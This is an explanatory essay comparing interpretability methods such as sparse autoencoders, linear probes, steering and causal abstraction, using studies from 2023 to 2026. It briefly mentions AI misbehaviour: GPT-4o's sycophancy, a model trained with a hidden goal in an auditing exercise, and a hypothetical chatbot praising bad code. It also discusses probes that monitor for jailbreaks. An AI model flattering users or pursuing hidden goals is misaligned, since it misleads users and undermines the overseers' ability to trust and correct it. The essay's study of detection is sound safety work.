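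This kind of imposed structure is better grounded than a label on a neuron, because the network does carry out the algorithm when training begins. But a small distance in weights doesn't guarantee a small change in method. Moving a million weights by 0.001 each covers the same Euclidean distance as moving a single weight by 1, yet the first change might only fine-tune the algorithm, while the second might disable one of its steps. Zhang and colleagues say only that the trained network "roughly retains" its original interpretation, so someone who needs to know what it does after training would still have to examine its internals.

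## When does starting from a human hypothesis work better?

People can also use their own ideas to study a network without changing it. They pick a concept, or write down an algorithm, and check whether the network contains it. By Olah's argument, this is risky because the guess may be wrong. But many practical questions about AI systems, such as whether a user is asking for help with a crime, start from a human concept. Some researchers think that working up from the network's parts is a poor way to answer any of these questions.

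### Can a terabyte fit into a paragraph?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that studying such systems from their smallest parts rarely works. Meteorologists, for example, don't track every molecule in the atmosphere. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that if such a short description were enough, the model could probably have been much simpler. A summary also tends to keep the general pattern and lose the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

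An older online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, gives rough numbers for this worry. One participant estimates that an explanation accounting for less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a very crude word predictor describes a model no better than GPT-3.5. By that estimate, an explanation could score 90% and cover only abilities that were never a safety concern. Another participant replies that the two models may differ mainly in a few crucial places, in which case the overall percentage isn't very informative.

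Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is bad, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used different text. In another, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, does one task. The parts of the model that the team identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

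Some of their other evidence is weaker. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect an answer but don't explain neurons or circuits. They also report that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but at that point it had only deprioritised research on sparse autoencoders. Hendrycks also helped develop the alternative that the essay recommends.

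The compression argument is better, but it counts against complete explanations, and a partial explanation can still be useful. It also applies to top-down methods. A single direction for honesty summarizes a model far more drastically than a circuit does, and it can also miss exceptions.

Potts has replied to sceptics in general, without mentioning this essay. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on studying. But people didn't design the weights, so this is only partly reassuring. He also lists cases where analysis led to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Such cases refute "roughly nonexistent", although few of them depended on a full account of a circuit.

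Potts concedes much more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused it. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term.

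### Finding a direction for a chosen concept

The alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer is representation engineering, which looks for a concept in the pattern of activity across many neurons. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for honesty. They collect examples in which the model is honest and examples in which it isn't, record the activations **a** for both, and subtract one average from the other:

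**w** = average of **a** (honest) − average of **a** (dishonest)

The weighted sum **a** · **w** then measures how honest a new answer looks. To make the model more honest, the researcher adds a multiple of **w** to its activations while it runs, a technique called steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, linear artificial tomography. This version pairs examples at random, takes the difference between the activations in each pair, scales these differences to the same length, and finds the direction along which they vary most.

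Hendrycks and Hiscott say they have used representation engineering to make models more honest and harder to trick, and to make them unlearn dangerous knowledge. However, Nanda said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the field of unlearning should rename itself "knowledge suppression", because a model can appear to have forgotten something it still stores.

The method can show that a model represents a chosen concept as a direction, and how moving the model's activations along that direction changes its behavior. But the direction also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If the honest answers happen to be longer, **w** will partly measure length. The method also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test, and it may fail if the chosen concept doesn't match the one the model uses, as happened with black and white in Othello-GPT.

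A direction that detects a concept well may be bad for steering. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept plus noise, and a second neuron contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But steering along the detector's direction would also change the second neuron, which the concept doesn't affect.

### Writing down the algorithm first

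Causal abstraction is the name for the method, mentioned earlier, of testing a hypothesised algorithm by swapping stored values between inputs.

For example, a network might add three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, or by adding the last two and then the first. Give it 2, 3 and 4, for which the answer is 9. Then run it on 5, 1 and 8, and copy the supposed intermediate value from the second run into the first:

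| Hypothesis | Value in first run | Value copied in | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the first two first | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Adds the last two first | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Doesn't use this value | none | none | 9 |

The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the prediction is right. Activation patching is a simpler related method that shows where a network stores something without testing a whole algorithm. In Nanda's example, a researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth plays, but makes one part of the model behave as if the question were about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part contains the relevant knowledge.

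In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu, Potts and colleagues used causal abstraction to study how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, determines whether a price lies between two limits. They wrote down several methods the model might use, then tested them by swapping internal activations between inputs. The results supported the idea that Alpaca checks the price against each limit separately, and gave much less support to the idea that it measures the price's distance from the midpoint.

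Starting from human hypotheses is a good way to choose between them, and it works on models much too large to read weight by weight. But if the model's real method isn't among the candidates, the researcher learns only that none of them fits, or that one fits fairly well. A good fit is also weak evidence if the researcher allows too many ways of reading a value from the activations, as Sutter and colleagues proved.

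### A theory that predicted a fractal

The best example of theory coming first is probably work by Adam Shai and colleagues in 2024. They worked out what a network must track to predict a sequence as well as possible, and only then looked inside one.

Suppose a process is always in one of three hidden states. At each step, it stays where it is 90% of the time and moves to each of the other states 5% of the time. It then prints a letter. State 1 usually prints A, state 2 prints B and state 3 prints C, but each prints either of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. Someone who sees only the letters can't know the state, but can work out the chance of each one:

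| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, then A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Each row is a belief state, and since its three probabilities add up to 1, it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to guess the next letter would contain this shape. They trained one, fitted a linear map from its activations to the three probabilities, and found the fractal.

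The researchers also tried a process in which different belief states can give the same odds for the next letter but different odds for later ones. The network still represented these states differently, although the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see it.

It's hard to imagine someone finding this by going through neurons one at a time, and a sparse autoencoder might well have broken the triangle into separate features. The researchers succeeded by starting from a hypothesis about what any good predictor needs to know, which is safer than a guess based on how a person would do the task. But they could calculate the belief states only because they had designed the process, and nobody can write down the process that produces English text. Like any probe, the linear map also can't show that the network uses the information.

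### Probes against autoencoders

When the concept is known, researchers can compare the two approaches directly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to do what it would normally refuse). They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

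The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to do well on new jailbreaks, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. They compared detectors by the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A detector based on the single best autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks.

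One reason is that the autoencoder loses information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts and by 0.048 on new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations reduced the drop on new kinds to 0.039.

The autoencoder was useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, and it could separate them because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference and others like it, which presumably helped the plain probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also catch such flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results"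 that disappeared once they tried harder to find a good alternative.

Sam Marks, who studies interpretability at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment doesn't really test autoencoders, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce detectors that work better on new jailbreaks. A commenter in the same discussion added that the model's own concept might differ slightly from "harmful intent" as people label it. An autoencoder that found the model's version would do worse in this comparison but might be better for predicting what the model will do.

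Both points are reasonable, and the second is close to Olah's argument. But they don't help someone who needs to block harmful requests. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that this experiment was only one of several disappointments, and that good uses should be easier to find if autoencoders worked as well as people had hoped.

Probes also need very little extra computation, because they reuse activations the model already produces. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes that did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute.

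The near-perfect score from 2025 doesn't carry over to every real setting. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes trained on short inputs perform poorly on long ones, and proposed new designs to address this. Part of the problem may be that longer inputs give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a probe checks every token and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on each. If these errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless inputs that are 100 tokens long, but 63% of those that are 100,000 tokens long.

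### Steering towards 500 concepts

Wu and colleagues compared methods for detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. For steering, they gave the model an ordinary instruction while pushing it towards a concept. Another language model then gave the answer marks from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

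with a score of 0 if any mark is 0. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The table shows the averages, with detection scored in the same way as in the DeepMind study.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Further training (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
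| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is excellent at detection but almost useless for steering, as the example with two neurons suggests. The autoencoder does badly at both. When Wu and colleagues chose its features using their labelled examples instead of automatic labels, its detection score rose to 0.917, so the automatic labels caused much of its poor detection. Its steering score didn't improve.

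These results favour starting from a known concept, but they offer only limited support for representation engineering. The earlier version of that method was worse than the autoencoder at steering, and asking a model to talk about something worked better than any other way of making it do so.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) defends autoencoders by giving their features better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in the table but was worse than prompting. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for testing what a feature means than for running a product.

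However, Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from the automatic labels of existing autoencoder features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs of features and tags that matched best. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for whatever concept a user has in mind. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports that choosing features more carefully improved steering in all three models it compared. But *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) cautions that features trained to reconstruct activations may not be useful for steering.

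### When nobody knows the concept

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that most of the bad results for autoencoders come from detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept. Autoencoders do better when the goal is to find the concept, as when researchers asked what Claude 3.5 Haiku represents while it adds two numbers. In another study, researchers used an autoencoder to find out what makes people click on news headlines. The answer might be as familiar as surprise, but the researchers don't have to think of it in advance.

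This distinction fits the evidence well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were known. Methods other than autoencoders can also work well for discovery. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with an autoencoder won easily, but Marks, who led the experiment, said that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well.

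Nanda, who leads the DeepMind interpretability team, entered the field hoping that researchers could understand nearly everything important in a model, partly because of Olah's work on image classifiers and his own on modular addition. By 2025, he thought this ambitious version of interpretability hadn't worked out. He had gone from seeing "a low chance this is an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal", and had become "a big convert to probes".

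His team made the change official in December 2025 with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The post recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety and measuring progress on a task that stands in for it. It advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, including reading what the model writes, and to invent more complicated ones only when these fail.

Nanda still sees value in open-ended exploration. He told 80,000 Hours that models often use concepts and algorithms that nobody expected, and that a researcher who starts with the wrong idea can get very confused. He thinks autoencoders are extremely useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers can then test more rigorously with other methods. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, curiosity-driven projects can be very effective but often get sidetracked, so researchers should set a time limit and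 then check what they found on a concrete task.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *A Pragmatic Vision* leaves some room for this, because the practical test can come after the exploration. But it also sets a time limit, which Darwin would have had trouble meeting because he took about twenty years to publish his theory.

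### From small parts to large questions

Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he cares most about how a network behaves, although his method of studying neurons and features is "very microscopic". Claims about small parts are easier to check but further from questions about behavior, so researchers have a "ladder to climb". He hopes that they will eventually find larger structures in networks, comparable to the organs of an animal.

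Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with a network's highest-level structure. Olah thinks this is hard mainly because of superposition. When features overlap, the larger structures are difficult to see until someone has correctly separated the smaller parts.

The success of probes suggests that researchers can sometimes start from a high-level concept instead of working up to it from low-level details. The interviewer from 80,000 Hours told Nanda that nobody would explain the Second World War with particle physics. Nanda answered that it is easy to find analogies for either side, and gave the example that many cancer treatments depend on knowing about cells. He also pointed out that no atom corresponds to the economic forces in wartime Britain, whereas a language model sometimes has a single direction for something that abstract. If people can supply good examples of the concept, a probe can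 find such a direction without anyone understanding the rest of the network.

But knowing that a concept is present doesn't explain how the model uses it. The DeepMind probe worked because a jailbroken model still represents a harmful request as harmful. According to Nanda, the jailbreak stops this representation from leading to a refusal. A probe is enough to block the request, but someone who wants to know how the jailbreak prevents the refusal has to trace the steps between the representation and the model's response, and may find some that they didn't expect.

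### Choosing a method for two different jobs

Suppose a company wants to stop people from using its chatbot to make biological weapons. It knows what it is looking for, so it should start with a probe. To train it, the company needs examples of dangerous requests and of harmless ones on similar subjects, such as questions from biology students. It should test the probe on jailbreaks and long documents that were not in the training examples, and check whether the probe has learned something irrelevant, like question marks.

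Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and the probe catches 95 of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A slower and more accurate classifier then has to check only about 10,100 requests, or 1% of the traffic. If it keeps 90 of the dangerous requests and 1% of the false alarms, people have to review about 190 requests a day, and none of this requires a list of everything else the model represents.

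Now suppose the company wants to know whether the chatbot has learned anything else worrying. It can't train a probe, because it has no examples of a problem that nobody has thought of. It could use an autoencoder to list features that are active in unexpected contexts, search the training data, or talk to the chatbot at length and follow up anything strange. For instance, if a feature for flattery is active when the chatbot reviews a user's code, the chatbot may be praising bad work.

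That is only a hypothesis, but it gives the company a concept to test. It can collect reviews of good and bad code, train a probe for undeserved praise, and see whether suppressing the feature makes the reviews more honest. If the search finds nothing, the company learns much less, because an autoencoder can miss most of the features, as it did in the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues.
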